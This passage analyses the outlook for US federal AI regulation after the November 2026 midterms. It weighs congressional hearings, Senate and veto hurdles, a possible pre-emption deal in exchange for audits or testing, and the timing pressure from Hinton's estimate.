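The elections in November improved the prospects for a federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). The AI policy publication Transformer judged strong legislation much more likely after the elections (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). It noted that campaign groups funded by the AI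 industry had done poorly and groups favouring safety had done well, although AI seems to have decided few races.

A majority can hold hearings and order executives to testify and produce documents without the president's approval. Passing a law is harder, because most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump repeated his opposition to robust regulation two weeks after the elections. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

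Congress could conceivably pre-empt state AI laws in return for something like the Illinois audits or compulsory government testing. AI companies would get the single national rule they want, and Democrats would get duties that a court can enforce. Trump has asked Congress for pre-emption and might accept some conditions to get it. Full pre-market approval looks much less likely, since it would give officials a power over companies that he has consistently refused to seek.

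Hinton's timetable makes this harder still. He thinks a year or two is left, which counted from October 2026 ends by October 2028 at the latest, and Trump is due to remain president until January 2029. Any federal approval system created in that time will need Trump's signature unless Congress can override his veto.
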